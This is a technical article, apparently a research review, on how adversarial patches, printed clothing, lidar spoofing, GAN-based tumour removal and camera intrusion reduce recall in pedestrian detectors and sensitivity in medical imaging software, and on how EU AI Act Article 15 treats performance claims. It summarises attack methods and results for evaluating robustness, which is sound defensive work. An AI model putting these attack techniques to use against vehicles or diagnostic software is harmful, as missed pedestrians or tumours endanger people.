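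They propose testing both properties on the boxes that a deployed system would report, using LRP to choose each detector's threshold. Their calibration measure, LaECE₀, groups boxes by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the average overlap. They corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which takes little compute and maps raw scores to new ones along a curve that never falls. Across 14 detectors, this reduced the error from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9% and hardly changed accuracy.

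These measures make it possible to describe a detector's performance in one sentence. At its chosen thresholds, Co-DETR finds 77.3% of objects, 89.9% of its detections are correct, and its correct boxes overlap their objects by 81.2% on average. A buyer can use this description, which lacks only the equivalent figures under attack, since both Five AI studies tested natural changes and image corruptions but no attacks.

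A detector can be well calibrated and still miss objects under attack. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that LaACE, a close relative of LaECE₀, has the drawback of not accounting for missed objects. If an attack pushes the scores of three out of four pedestrians below the threshold, those three drop out of the calculation, and the calibration error for the remaining one may be zero. Recalibrating the scores doesn't recover the other three. It keeps the boxes in nearly the same order, so if the threshold moves with the scores, the system reports nearly the same boxes as before.

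### Attacks designed for the product

A manufacturer could run a weak attack and publish a flattering result. Researchers who evaluate defences therefore insist on adaptive attacks, built with knowledge of the defence. Suppose a product has an input filter that gives each image $x'$ a suspicion score $g(x')$ and rejects the image if that score reaches $\gamma$. An attacker who ignores the filter minimises the confidence score alone. An adaptive attacker solves

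$$\min_{x' \in B(x)} s(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x') < \gamma$$

where $B(x)$ again contains the changes that the budget allows. The difference can be large. Imagine 100 tumours that the product normally flags. The first attacker pushes 90 below the threshold, but the filter catches 85 of those, so only 5 slip through. The adaptive attacker might get 70 past both checks. A claim based on the first test would be badly wrong.

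*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a way to spot implausible claims about such filters. Suppose a classifier with a filter either gives the right label or rejects the image for every change up to size $\epsilon$. Tramèr proves that anyone could turn it into a classifier that never rejects and gives the right label for every change up to $\epsilon/2$. When the filter rejects an altered image, the new classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image the filter accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the unaltered original is within range. Any image it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the label is right.

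The search is far too slow for a product, but the result is useful for checking reported performance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, a filter with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255 would imply that a classifier could reach 90% robust accuracy against changes of 4 levels. The best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published filters, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. By then, researchers including Tramèr had completely broken many of these filters.

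In 2020, Tramèr and three co-authors defeated thirteen published defences, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Developers are probably poor judges of their own defences, so an outside team should run the attack behind a performance claim.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law comes closer to this view than the American and UN rules. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The manufacturer must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The system must also resist unauthorised third parties' attempts to alter its outputs. Where appropriate, its protections must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

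The article doesn't connect these duties. A manufacturer could declare 94% sensitivity in the instructions, describe a signature check in its technical file, and never measure sensitivity under attack. Article 13 goes a little further by requiring the instructions to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the manufacturer tested the system, along with known circumstances that could affect it. This creates an unfortunate incentive not to measure recall under attack, because a manufacturer that had measured it at 41% would find it hard to justify leaving that out, while one that had never measured it would have nothing to disclose.

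The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits an intruder better than it fits the insurer in Finlayson's example, who is entitled to handle the images.

Article 15 applies to most medical imaging software. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product laws and an outside body must assess it. EU device rules require this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, because they place it in class IIa or above. A triage program like Annalise's would therefore qualify as high-risk if sold in Europe.

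Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act lists vehicle type-approval law in a separate group of product laws. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so Article 15 doesn't require a carmaker to declare its pedestrian detector's recall or to defend the detector against printed patches.

The original start date for medical devices was August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that Parliament and Council negotiators provisionally agreed on in May 2026, moves it to August 2, 2028. Products already on sale by the start date come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices into the same group as vehicles. If it becomes law, Article 15 will no longer apply directly to imaging software either.

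### What a full claim would contain

The table sets out a complete claim for an invented program that flags chest X-rays showing a possible tumour.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Use and test set | Adults; 900 X-rays from five hospitals, 300 with a tumour |
| Operating threshold | 0.30, fixed before the test |
| Sensitivity without attack | 94.0% (282 of 300; 95% interval 90.7–96.2%) |
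| Specificity without attack | 90.0% (540 of 600; 95% interval 87.3–92.2%) |
| Attacker's knowledge | The full network and the threshold |
| Perturbation budget | At most 2 brightness levels in 255 for any pixel |
| Attack strength | 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starts, keeping the lowest score; run by an outside team |
| Recall under attack | At most 41.0% (123 of 300; 95% interval 35.6–46.6%) |

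The last row counts all 300 tumours, including the 18 that the program misses even without an attack. Researchers often report an attack success rate instead, which covers only the cases the system found before the attack. Here the attack hid 159 of those 282 tumours, a success rate of 56%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 44%, which slightly overstates the recall.

If a product has an input filter, its performance claim should also include how many unaltered X-rays the filter rejects, because a filter that rejects everything would block every attack. For a detector that draws boxes, the claim should state how much a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as correct, and should give false alarms per image instead of specificity.

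A detector's accuracy under attack does not show its recall. In the 2018 experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, an attack prepared on a substitute model cut a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to 15.1%. They altered both healthy and diseased images and did not report recall separately, so those figures don't show how many collapsed lungs the classifier would have missed.

### Upper limits and arbitrary budgets

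The main objection is that 41% recall is not a worst case. A stronger attack might reduce recall to 20%, and testing cannot rule that out. The confidence interval doesn't help, because it accounts only for which patients happened to be in the test. The objection is correct, which is why the last row of the table is marked "at most". A buyer who mistook 41% for a guaranteed minimum would be worse informed than one who had never seen the figure. A guaranteed minimum requires a mathematical proof about the network.

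An upper limit is still informative when it is low. If one attack within the budget cuts recall to 41%, worst-case recall on those X-rays can't be higher than 41%, whatever attacks are developed later. High figures deserve much less trust, because a claim of 90% under attack may mean that the product is robust or that the testers failed to find a stronger attack.

Testers can tighten the limit by running several attacks and keeping the lowest score for each X-ray. If $x_i^{(k)}$ is the version of X-ray $i$ that attack $k$ produces, with $k = 0$ for the unaltered image, then

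$$R_{\text{attack}}(t) \le \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Big\{\,i : \min_k s\big(x_i^{(k)}\big) \ge t\,\Big\}$$

Suppose a program flags 94 of 100 tumours. One attack hides 40 of those 94 and another hides 35, with 20 hidden by both. Recall is 54% under the first attack and 59% under the second. Together the attacks hide 55 tumours, so recall is at most 39% when both are considered.

Critics also say that budgets are arbitrary, because nothing about tumours makes 2 brightness levels the right number. Tests of emergency braking involve a similar choice, since the authorities had to pick a speed for the pedestrian dummy. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by publishing recall at several budgets, for example 94% with no change, 71% at 1 level, 41% at 2 and 6% at 4. These figures also reveal weak attacks. An attacker with a large enough budget can erase the tumour from the image, so if recall levels off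 at 30% as the budget grows, the attack is too weak to show that the product is robust.

Some attack budgets follow from ordinary practice. Finlayson and colleagues note that rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to fool a network, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle. The intended use includes the worst of these angles, so even a manufacturer that excludes attackers from its claim has reason to test it.

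The cost of testing is a more practical objection. A company that can afford only one more study might learn more by testing new scanners or poor light than by testing an attack. Taylor and colleagues set a vehicle detector's threshold on clear daytime images so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects, but at night it missed between 28% and 36%. Darkness is also far more common on the road than adversarial patches. A small manufacturer should probably test natural conditions first. But running a known attack on an existing test set requires no new patients or labels, so it costs little compared with a clinical study.

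Comparing products is harder, because a hospital can't rank two detectors if one manufacturer reports recall under an attack budget of 1 brightness level and the other uses a budget of 4. Someone would have to set common budgets for each use, as Euro NCAP does with its crash scenarios. Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, and those benchmarks would be a natural place to set the budgets.

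## How much recall is lost in vehicle perception

A patch pasted onto people in everyday photographs cut the recall of one detector, Grounding DINO Tiny, from 98% to about 37% at a threshold of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.1, the same patch left recall at about 95%. These figures derive from tests by Liang and colleagues, who ran six detectors at four thresholds each. Most other experiments on pedestrians and vehicles use a single threshold, or report average precision (AP) and no threshold. None of the experiments described here involved an attack on a production car.

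### The same patch at several thresholds

Liang and colleagues designed a separate patch for each detector, with full knowledge of that detector, using 1,324 photographs that each showed one person. They pasted the patch onto the people in 331 other photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported no box that overlapped the person by at least 0.5.

Three of the detectors recognise a fixed list of classes, and their usual threshold is 0.5. The table shows how often the patch hid the person from each.

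| Threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2% | 40.7% | 34.7% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 56.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| 0.7 | 83.8% | 67.9% | 68.6% |

The other three work from text prompts, usually at a threshold of 0.3.

| Threshold | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO Tiny | Grounding DINO Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 29.3% | 22.5% |
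| 0.3 | 18.2% | 63.6% | 54.9% |
| 0.4 | 23.1% | 81.2% | 77.4% |

Raising the threshold makes every detector easier to fool, but by very different amounts. The attack's success rate against YOLO11s rises by 17 percentage points between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.7. Its success rate against Grounding DINO Tiny rises by 77 points between 0.1 and 0.4. An operator who raised Grounding DINO Tiny's threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 to reduce false alarms would also let the patch hide 81% of people instead of 64%.

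### From success rate to recall

These percentages do not translate directly into recall, because Liang and colleagues count only photographs in which the detector still found the person behind a plain grey patch. They exclude people the detector misses even without a patch and people it misses because of the grey patch.

Counting only the pedestrians still detected with a grey patch is a fair way to measure what the adversarial pattern contributes, but it understates the attack's total effect. Suppose the grey patch hides 10% of pedestrians and the adversarial pattern hides 60% of the rest. If the pattern also hides everyone the grey patch does, the attacker has hidden 64% of pedestrians.

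The paper's percentages imply that the set of counted photographs also changes with the threshold, although the paper does not state this. The detailed results for Grounding DINO Tiny at a threshold of 0.3 correspond to 206 failures in 324 photographs. At 0.1 the failure rate is 4.5%, which is impossible with 324 photographs because 14 failures would be 4.3% and 15 would be 4.6%. Fifteen failures out of 330 or 331 would fit. The detector finds a few more people behind the grey patch at the lower threshold, so more photographs count.

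Let $N$ be the number of photographs, $G_t$ the set that counts at threshold $t$, and $c(t)$ the success rate over that set. Recall under attack then lies between two limits:

$$\frac{|G_t|}{N}\,\big(1-c(t)\big)\ \le\ R_{\text{attack}}(t)\ \le\ \frac{|G_t|}{N}\,\big(1-c(t)\big)+\frac{N-|G_t|}{N}$$

The upper limit assumes that the detector finds everyone in the excluded photographs. For Grounding DINO Tiny at a threshold of 0.3, the lower limit is 118 of 331 people and the upper limit is 125, or 36% to 38%. These limits are close only because the grey patch hid few people from this detector. Without any patch, the detector found 324 of the 331. At a threshold of 0.1, recall under attack is about 95%.

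### Lowered scores and lost boxes

If 0.1 is the lowest usable threshold, the same results show roughly how much recall was lost to lowered scores and how much to removed detections. The experiment did not measure false alarms at 0.1, so that threshold may be too low to be usable.

| Detector | Hidden at usual threshold | Still hidden at 0.1 | Share of misses recovered at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3% | 67.2% | 14% |
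| YOLO26s | 65.3% | 40.7% | 38% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9% | 34.7% | 44% |
| YOLO-World | 18.2% | 11.1% | 39% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6% | 4.5% | 93% |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9% | 3.6% | 93% |

Against the two Grounding DINO models, the attack works almost entirely by lowering scores. Against YOLO11s, it mostly removes detections, or has an effect that a user couldn't distinguish from removal. The other three models fall in between. The last column is approximate because the counted photographs differ between thresholds. Its values are probably a little too low, since the photographs that count only at 0.1 show people the detector could barely find behind a grey patch, and those people should be the easiest to hide.

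The split also reflects how Liang and colleagues built the attack. Their program kept lowering the highest score for 500 passes through the training photographs, with no stopping point at the 0.5 threshold. An attacker who stopped just below the threshold, to keep the pattern fainter or smaller, would leave more recoverable boxes. The results for YOLO11s might then look much more like those for Grounding DINO.

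### The same patches on street scenes

Liang and colleagues also tested the patches on 999 daytime images from Waymo's cars, each showing one person. At the usual thresholds, the patches hid 86.1% of the counted people from YOLO11s and 80.4% from RT-DETRv2, but 38.7% from YOLO26s.

YOLO11s and YOLO26s each have about 9.5 million parameters and, without a patch, find about 75% of the people in these images. A carmaker comparing them on ordinary recall would have no reason to prefer either, but one patch attack succeeds more than twice as often against one model as against the other. This is a good reason to measure recall under attack separately, although a different attack might reverse the models' ranking.

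Grounding DINO Tiny failed on 62.1% of the counted street images, close to its rate on everyday photographs, but the failures were different. It reported no box in only 8.8% of the street images, put a box on the patch in 16.6%, and put one somewhere else in 36.7%. Some of these images may also contain a correct box scoring below 0.3, as many of the everyday photographs did. The threshold tests used only the everyday photographs, so the 93% recovery rate may not hold for street images.

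If the detector draws a box around only the patch, it counts as a miss, but a car might still brake for it because the patch is on the pedestrian. The danger is that software that estimates distance from the size of the box would place the pedestrian too far away, since the box is much smaller than the person.

### Printed clothing at a threshold of 0.5

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé started this line of research in 2019 with a printed patch that lowered a detector's objectness score for a person holding it in front of their body. More recent attacks cover more of the body. *AdvSerial* prints a repeating texture on whole garments, which cover about 85% of the wearer in its computer-rendered training images. The researchers filmed people wearing the clothes with a surveillance camera mounted at a height of 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors.

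At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv5n missed the person wearing the adversarial texture in 392 of 525 images, for a recall of 25%. The texture lowered the average person score from 0.84 to 0.39. Scores on the attacked images ranged from 0 to about 0.6, so the 133 wearers it detected must have scored between 0.5 and about 0.6, and the 392 it missed must have averaged 0.32 to 0.36. Many of those 392 would probably be detected at a threshold of 0.25, the default in Ultralytics' software.

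In ten videos of people in various postures, the detector found everyone in ordinary clothes. It found people wearing the texture 9% of the time when they stood still, 16% when they ran and 36% when they walked. Movement helped the detector because swinging arms break up the pattern and expose parts of the body it doesn't cover. Recall still fell by almost two-thirds for walking, the most relevant posture for a pedestrian crossing a road.

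A car's camera sits much lower than 5 metres and records the clothes from the front or side. The clothes might work better or worse from that position.

### Patch tests that report only average precision

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed each patch to lower detection scores, reduce the boxes' overlap with the person, and make duplicate removal discard boxes that would otherwise have survived. On INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, patches designed for the detector under attack left YOLOv8 with a mean AP of 7.4%, YOLOv9 with 7.0% and Faster R-CNN with 28.4%.

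These evaluations use the detector's output before the attack as the ground truth, so the starting AP is 100% by definition. A pedestrian the detector had already missed is not counted, and a signpost it had mistaken for a person counts as a person it should detect.

A low AP does put a ceiling on recall, but only if the precision at the operating threshold is also known. The usual way of calculating AP takes, at each level of recall, the best precision available at that level or higher. With $P(t)$ as precision at threshold $t$, this gives

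$$\text{AP} \ge R(t)\,P(t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(t) \le \frac{\text{AP}}{P(t)}$$

With an AP of 7% and a precision of 90%, recall can be at most 7.8%. With a precision of 20%, it could be as high as 35%. Yan and colleagues do not report precision, and they describe their mean AP as covering several overlap limits, so even this ceiling can't be calculated for a product that uses one limit. Their results show that the patches do serious damage, but it is unknown how many pedestrians a detector would miss at a threshold of 0.5, and how many of those it would report at 0.25.

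In the tests with a printed patch, volunteers wore a patch 24 centimetres square 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. The paper gives no threshold for these trials. They are nearly irrelevant to driving because a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road once the brakes are fully on.

### Patterns on paper and patterns in pixels

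Printing an adversarial pattern can remove most of its effect. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for vehicle roofs, to be seen by a drone looking almost straight down. They measured the colours their own printer could produce, limited their program to those colours, and removed any detail too fine for the drone's camera to resolve.

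In simulation, the decals hid vehicles from four detectors 2.9% to 6.8% of the time. Comparison decals of the same size, included to measure the effect of having any object on the roof, hid them 1.1% to 4.9% of the time. The pattern itself therefore added at most 2.6 percentage points. Without such a comparison, a published attack success rate could consist largely of misses that a plain decal would also cause.

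The successful attacks clearly worked by lowering the vehicle's score. In three that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate, the score fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just under the detection threshold. A slightly lower threshold would have restored the detections.

The printed decals had no measurable effect, but the test was too small to rule out the simulated success rate of 12.1%. It could rule out only rates above 13.3%. The 12.1% must be for segmentation models, which label every pixel, because the decals fooled them more often than detectors and no detector had a rate close to that.

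Much of the weakness came from using one decal for every vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate decal for each of 24 images to fool a segmentation model. These succeeded every time, even with printable colours, while the general-purpose printable decal succeeded on 42% of the same images. Results for single digital images are a poor guide to how a printed object will perform, because a printed pattern can't be redesigned for every new angle and distance as a digital one can.

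The low scores for the decals may also partly reflect faults in the attack program. One of the segmentation models seemed immune at first, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, but the rate rose to 5.9% after Shrestha and colleagues fixed a fault in the search for a pattern. A similar fault could have gone unnoticed in any study that reports a robust detector.

Painted vehicles may be easier to disguise than tests with decals suggest. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected camouflage onto small model vehicles and photographed them with a smartphone. The detector's confidence was clearly lower than on uncamouflaged models. However, a projector avoids the limits of ink, and a drop in confidence affects a product's detections only if the confidence falls below the threshold.

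### Attackers who have never seen the detector

A patch is usually much less effective against a detector it was not designed for. The *AdvSerial* texture designed for YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector 90% of the time. Newer detectors in the same family detected more wearers, with recall of 64% for YOLOv8n, 67% for YOLOv10n and 92% for YOLOv12n. The paper reports a success rate against Faster R-CNN of 79% in one comparison and 4% to 30% in another for textures designed on YOLO models, so it is unclear how well the attack transfers to a different kind of detector.

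Old adversarial patterns seem to lose their effect on newer detectors. Some of Liang and colleagues' photographs show people in real shirts printed with patterns designed for earlier detectors, and all six detectors they tested found every one of these people. An attacker who prints a well-known pattern from 2020 on a shirt will probably still be detected.

Other patterns transfer well between detectors. The camouflage textures in *VFACamou* (2026) reached success rates of 93% against Faster R-CNN, 66% against YOLOv8, 56% against YOLOv9 and 40% against YOLOv3. A manufacturer may gain some protection by keeping its network secret, but would be unwise to estimate how much without testing.

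*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* describes an attack that doesn't need the detection model. The attacker breaks into the computer behind a roadside camera and covers each pedestrian with background from an earlier frame. In a test on 191 frames from an intersection in South Carolina, the attack removed 97.6% of a YOLO26 detector's detections at the lower image resolution and 91.2% at the higher one, using a threshold of 0.20. At the same threshold, it removed about 87% of Faster R-CNN's detections.

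The program replaces the pedestrian's pixels with an earlier view of the empty background, so no threshold would bring back a correct detection. Many of the failures occurred because the program couldn't find such a view and left the pedestrian in place. The method also relies on a fixed camera, and a moving car would rarely have a matching earlier view to copy.

### Hiding vehicles from lidar

Lidar attacks also require no knowledge of the detector. *ATLAS* simulates a roadside attacker who fires laser pulses at the sensor while it scans the target, so that the true reflections don't register. The simulation uses recorded drives from Waymo and removal rates that other researchers measured with real equipment. It selects a vehicle, tracks it across frames, and deletes most of the lidar points in a sector centred on that vehicle. The attack runs for 32 frames, about 3.2 seconds, then pauses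 for the same time. Within an attack period, it sometimes fails to fire, with a probability that depends on the distance.

The table gives results for two of the nine detectors. CenterPoint uses one lidar scan at a time, while PTT also uses detections from a 32-frame history. The miss rates count only frames in which the attack fired.

| Width of attacked sector | Points removed | CenterPoint misses target | PTT misses target |
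|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 97% | 90% | 68% |
| 20° | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 30° | 99% | 96% | 79% |
| 40° | 98% | 95% | 79% |
| 50° | 90% | 77% | 51% |
| 60° | 90% | 77% | 50% |

A few remaining points greatly improve PTT's chance of finding the target. It finds the target about a fifth of the time with 2% of the points left in a 40° sector, and half the time with 10% left in a 60° sector. The narrowest sector removes 97% of the points inside it but may not cover all of a nearby vehicle, which would explain why it is less effective than a 30° sector.

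Overall AP barely reflects these losses because it averages over every object in every scene, while the attacker targets only one. PTT misses the targeted vehicle in 79% of attacked frames, but its mean AP falls only from 74.9 without an attack to 72.2 with a 40° sector removed.

Vehicles that were still detected under attack received much lower scores. For most sector widths, fewer than 20% of these detections scored above 0.7. PTT's most common score for these vehicles was 0.59 to 0.76 lower than without the attack, depending on the width. *ATLAS* counts these detections without stating a score threshold, so its miss rates could be far too low for a product with a high threshold. If fewer than 20% of PTT's remaining detections score above 0.7 at a width of 60°, a product with a threshold of 0.7 would report under 10% of the attacked vehicles, instead of the 50% implied by the table.

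Detection returns almost as soon as the attack ends. With a 40° sector, PTT missed the target about 85% of the time at the height of the attack and about 10% of the time in the first clean frame, a tenth of a second later. The surviving scores returned to normal as more clean frames arrived. The detectors rely mainly on the current scan, so an attack does little lasting harm, but a long memory also gives them little protection while the attack continues.

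All the targets were vehicles. A pedestrian reflects fewer laser points and might be easier to hide, but the benchmark did not test this.

### The gap between these tests and a production car

These experiments used detectors that anyone can download, most of them trained on general photographs. A carmaker trains its own network on its own images, chooses its own threshold and normally publishes neither. The results don't show how much recall any particular car would lose. They also can't be used to rank cars, because YOLO11s and YOLO26s behaved so differently on the same streets.

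The most realistic combination, printed clothes filmed from a car, is also missing. *AdvSerial* used printed clothes and a stated threshold, but its camera was on a tall mount. Liang and colleagues used images taken from cars, but added the patches by computer. A useful test would put a walking person in printed clothes 10 to 50 metres ahead of a moving car and record the detector's raw scores in every frame. Repeating it with plain clothes of the same size and colour would show how much of the loss came from the pattern.

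Even that would measure only the detector, and a recall of 25% on single images could mean a slightly late stop or a collision.

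## How much sensitivity is lost in medical imaging

No published study appears to have measured how much sensitivity a cleared medical imaging product loses at its approved threshold under adversarial attack. Studies of attacks on lesion detectors also don't seem to report sensitivity at a fixed number of false alarms per scan. Researchers have instead attacked their own models, and most report only accuracy or the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The closest results come from a mammography study with a fixed threshold and a lung study that reports how far the scores of real nodules fell.

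### Mammograms with the cancer removed

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on mammograms from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh, 366 of whom had biopsy-proven cancer. They held out a tenth of the patients for testing. The classifier gives each image a single score and does not draw bounding boxes.

The researchers altered the test images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to make fake images and another to tell them from real ones. One generator removed cancerous tissue from images, and another added it to healthy ones. The researchers chose this over invisible noise because noise leaves the tumour visible, so a radiologist might notice that the software is wrong. GANs become unstable on very large images, so the researchers shrank the mammograms from as much as 4,096 by 3,328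 pixels to 1,728 by 1,408.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 44 of the 74 test images with cancer, a sensitivity of 59.5%. After the alteration, it missed 42 of those 44 (95.5%). If the attacker leaves the 30 already-missed images unaltered, sensitivity falls to 2 in 74, or 2.7%. The study's headline figure is that the attack fooled the classifier on 69.1% of correctly classified images. This is lower than 95.5% because it includes healthy images with added cancer, which fooled the classifier less often.

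A threshold of 0.5 is a programming convention. No screening programme would accept software that misses four cancers in ten, so a real product would use a lower threshold. The study doesn't show how many altered images would still have scored above that lower threshold.

The classifier's answer on these images is also arguably correct, because someone has painted out the tumour, and changing the threshold can't recover it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of the need to protect images than of how easily noise can push a score below a threshold.

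Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether each image was real, without making a diagnosis. In a set of 436 images, half of them fake, they recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes. For fakes with the cancer removed, the range was 24% to 68%.

The five radiologists then studied 100 real images alongside the altered versions and the differences between the two. When retested, two of them spotted more of the fakes in which cancer had been removed (one improved from 34% to 59%, the other from 68% to 84%), but the other three spotted fewer. One radiologist also accepted only 49% of real images as genuine, down from 65%. All five knew they were looking for fakes, which a radiologist in routine work would not, but they had no earlier scans of the same patients to compare.

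### Noise that lowers a nodule's score

*No Surprises* (Liu, Setio and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to a true score-lowering attack. Its detector, built at Siemens Healthineers, looks for lung nodules in CT scans in two stages. Several networks first propose about 100 candidates per scan, and another network then rescores each one so the system can discard false candidates.

The researchers added adversarial noise to the small cube of the scan around each real nodule and ran only the scoring network. Each candidate stayed in place, but the average score fell from 0.86 to 0.25. The strongest uniform random noise they tried lowered the average only to 0.81.

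They don't report sensitivity under attack, but the average score puts a ceiling on it. If half the nodules scored at least 0.6, for example, the average would be at least 0.3, since no score is negative. With $\bar s$ as the average score under attack, the share of nodules at or above threshold $t$ is therefore limited to

$$R_{\text{attack}}(t) \le \frac{\bar s}{t}$$

The scoring network would keep at most 50% of the attacked nodules at a threshold of 0.5, and at most 36% at a threshold of 0.7. The true shares could be much lower.

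A lower threshold would recover some of the nodules, but it is unclear how many false positives it would add. Random healthy patches of lung scored 0.14 on average, lower than the attacked nodules did. But the false candidates that reach the scoring network look more like nodules than random patches do, so they probably score higher.

Liu and colleagues measured false alarms only on clean scans, where the detector found about 91% of nodules at one false alarm per scan. Repeating that measurement on attacked scans would have filled the gap in the literature. It could also have shown whether noise that causes errors in the scoring network affects the earlier networks, which might no longer propose the nodule.

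Training the scoring network on attacked cubes kept the average score under attack at 0.91. On clean scans, sensitivity at one false alarm per scan rose by two points on the company's own test set and fell by two on scans from a national screening trial. The researchers appear to have computed the noise against the original network, so an attack aimed at the retrained one might reduce performance more.

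### What AUC and accuracy reveal about sensitivity

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value below 0.5 means the model tends to rank healthy cases above diseased ones. Like average precision, AUC stays the same if every score falls by the same amount, even when that puts every cancer's score below the threshold.

Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models*, attacked a model that compares a woman's current mammogram with one taken about a year earlier. The attacker had no access to this model and prepared the altered images on a substitute that used only the current mammogram. AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.21. When the substitute's network design differed from the target's, AUC fell only to 0.42, so keeping the design secret gave some protection, but the model still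 performed worse than guessing.

A more recent attack makes changes that look like natural variation. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) use an image generator, guided by a text description, to rebuild each X-ray. Their program adjusts the numerical form of that description until the rebuilt X-ray misleads the classifier.

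For models that detect 15 diseases at once, the researchers used separate images to set a threshold for each disease before the attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's score for every disease present fell below its threshold. This is close to the test a performance claim needs, but they reported the results as AUC.

An AUC can still limit sensitivity if the specificity under attack is known. On the ROC curve, sensitivity never falls as the share of false alarms rises. The area under the curve is therefore at least the sensitivity $R(t)$ multiplied by the specificity $S(t)$ at any threshold $t$, which gives

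$$R(t) \le \frac{\text{AUC}}{S(t)}$$

The table applies this limit to their three classifiers for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

| Classifier | AUC without attack | AUC under attack | Highest possible sensitivity at 90% specificity | Highest possible sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.39 | 43% | 78% |
| ResNet | 0.76 | 0.56 | 63% | 100% |
| EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.40 | 45% | 81% |

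The attack altered healthy X-rays too, so specificity at the original threshold may have dropped well below 90%. Without knowing the specificity under attack at that threshold, the AUC results are compatible with almost any loss of sensitivity. An attacker who only wanted to hide disease would leave the healthy X-rays unaltered, which would change the AUC.

A clinician gave the same reading before and after the attack for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the images in the 15-disease test. In the other 26%, the generator may have changed the visible signs of disease, so some of the classifier's new answers could be right. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that several radiologists should repeat this check.

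Accuracy is even harder to interpret because it depends on the share of test cases that are diseased. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites an accuracy of 23.9% for mammography models after changes of about one brightness level in 255. If 10% of the test images showed cancer (a figure chosen for illustration), that accuracy could mean a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 27%, or a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 15%.

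Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, is more informative about sensitivity when it is close to 0% or 100%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that the balanced accuracy of standard models fell to 0% under an attack limited to brightness changes of 4 levels out of 255. Their sensitivity was therefore also zero, since the average can be zero only if every recall is zero. A model trained to resist attacks kept a balanced accuracy of 73.9% on pneumonia X-rays, down from 83.7% without an attack. With two classes, that score is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 48% to 100%.

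Recall can also mean the share of lesion tissue that software outlines, rather than the share of lesions it detects. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026), which uses recall in this sense, one attack cut it from 0.76 to 0.52 and another cut it to 0.68. Software that outlines only half of a nodule's area measures the nodule poorly but has still found it.

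### Adversarial training on a CT phantom

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) measured a detector's performance before and after adversarial training. The detector looks for faint cylinders, 3 to 7 millimetres across, in CT images of a plastic test object called a phantom. Hospitals could use it to find the lowest radiation dose at which such objects remain visible. It predicts where the cylinder is and gives each image a confidence score, which the researchers group into four levels from "not present" to "certainly present".

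The researchers trained and tested five versions of the network on 30,000 images. Of the two attacks, one took a single gradient step and the other searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's output. During adversarial training, the program generated new attacks as the network learned. Retraining on a fixed set of attacked images had not helped.

| Attack on the confidence level | Success before training | Success after training |
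|---|---|---|
| Smallest-change search | 52% | 7% |
| Single gradient step, at its most effective | about 75% | about 60% |

After training, the single-step attack needed a larger change to the image to reach its highest success rate, and it almost never worked with small changes. When the training also included attacks on the predicted position, the attack that searches for the smallest change succeeded 13% of the time.

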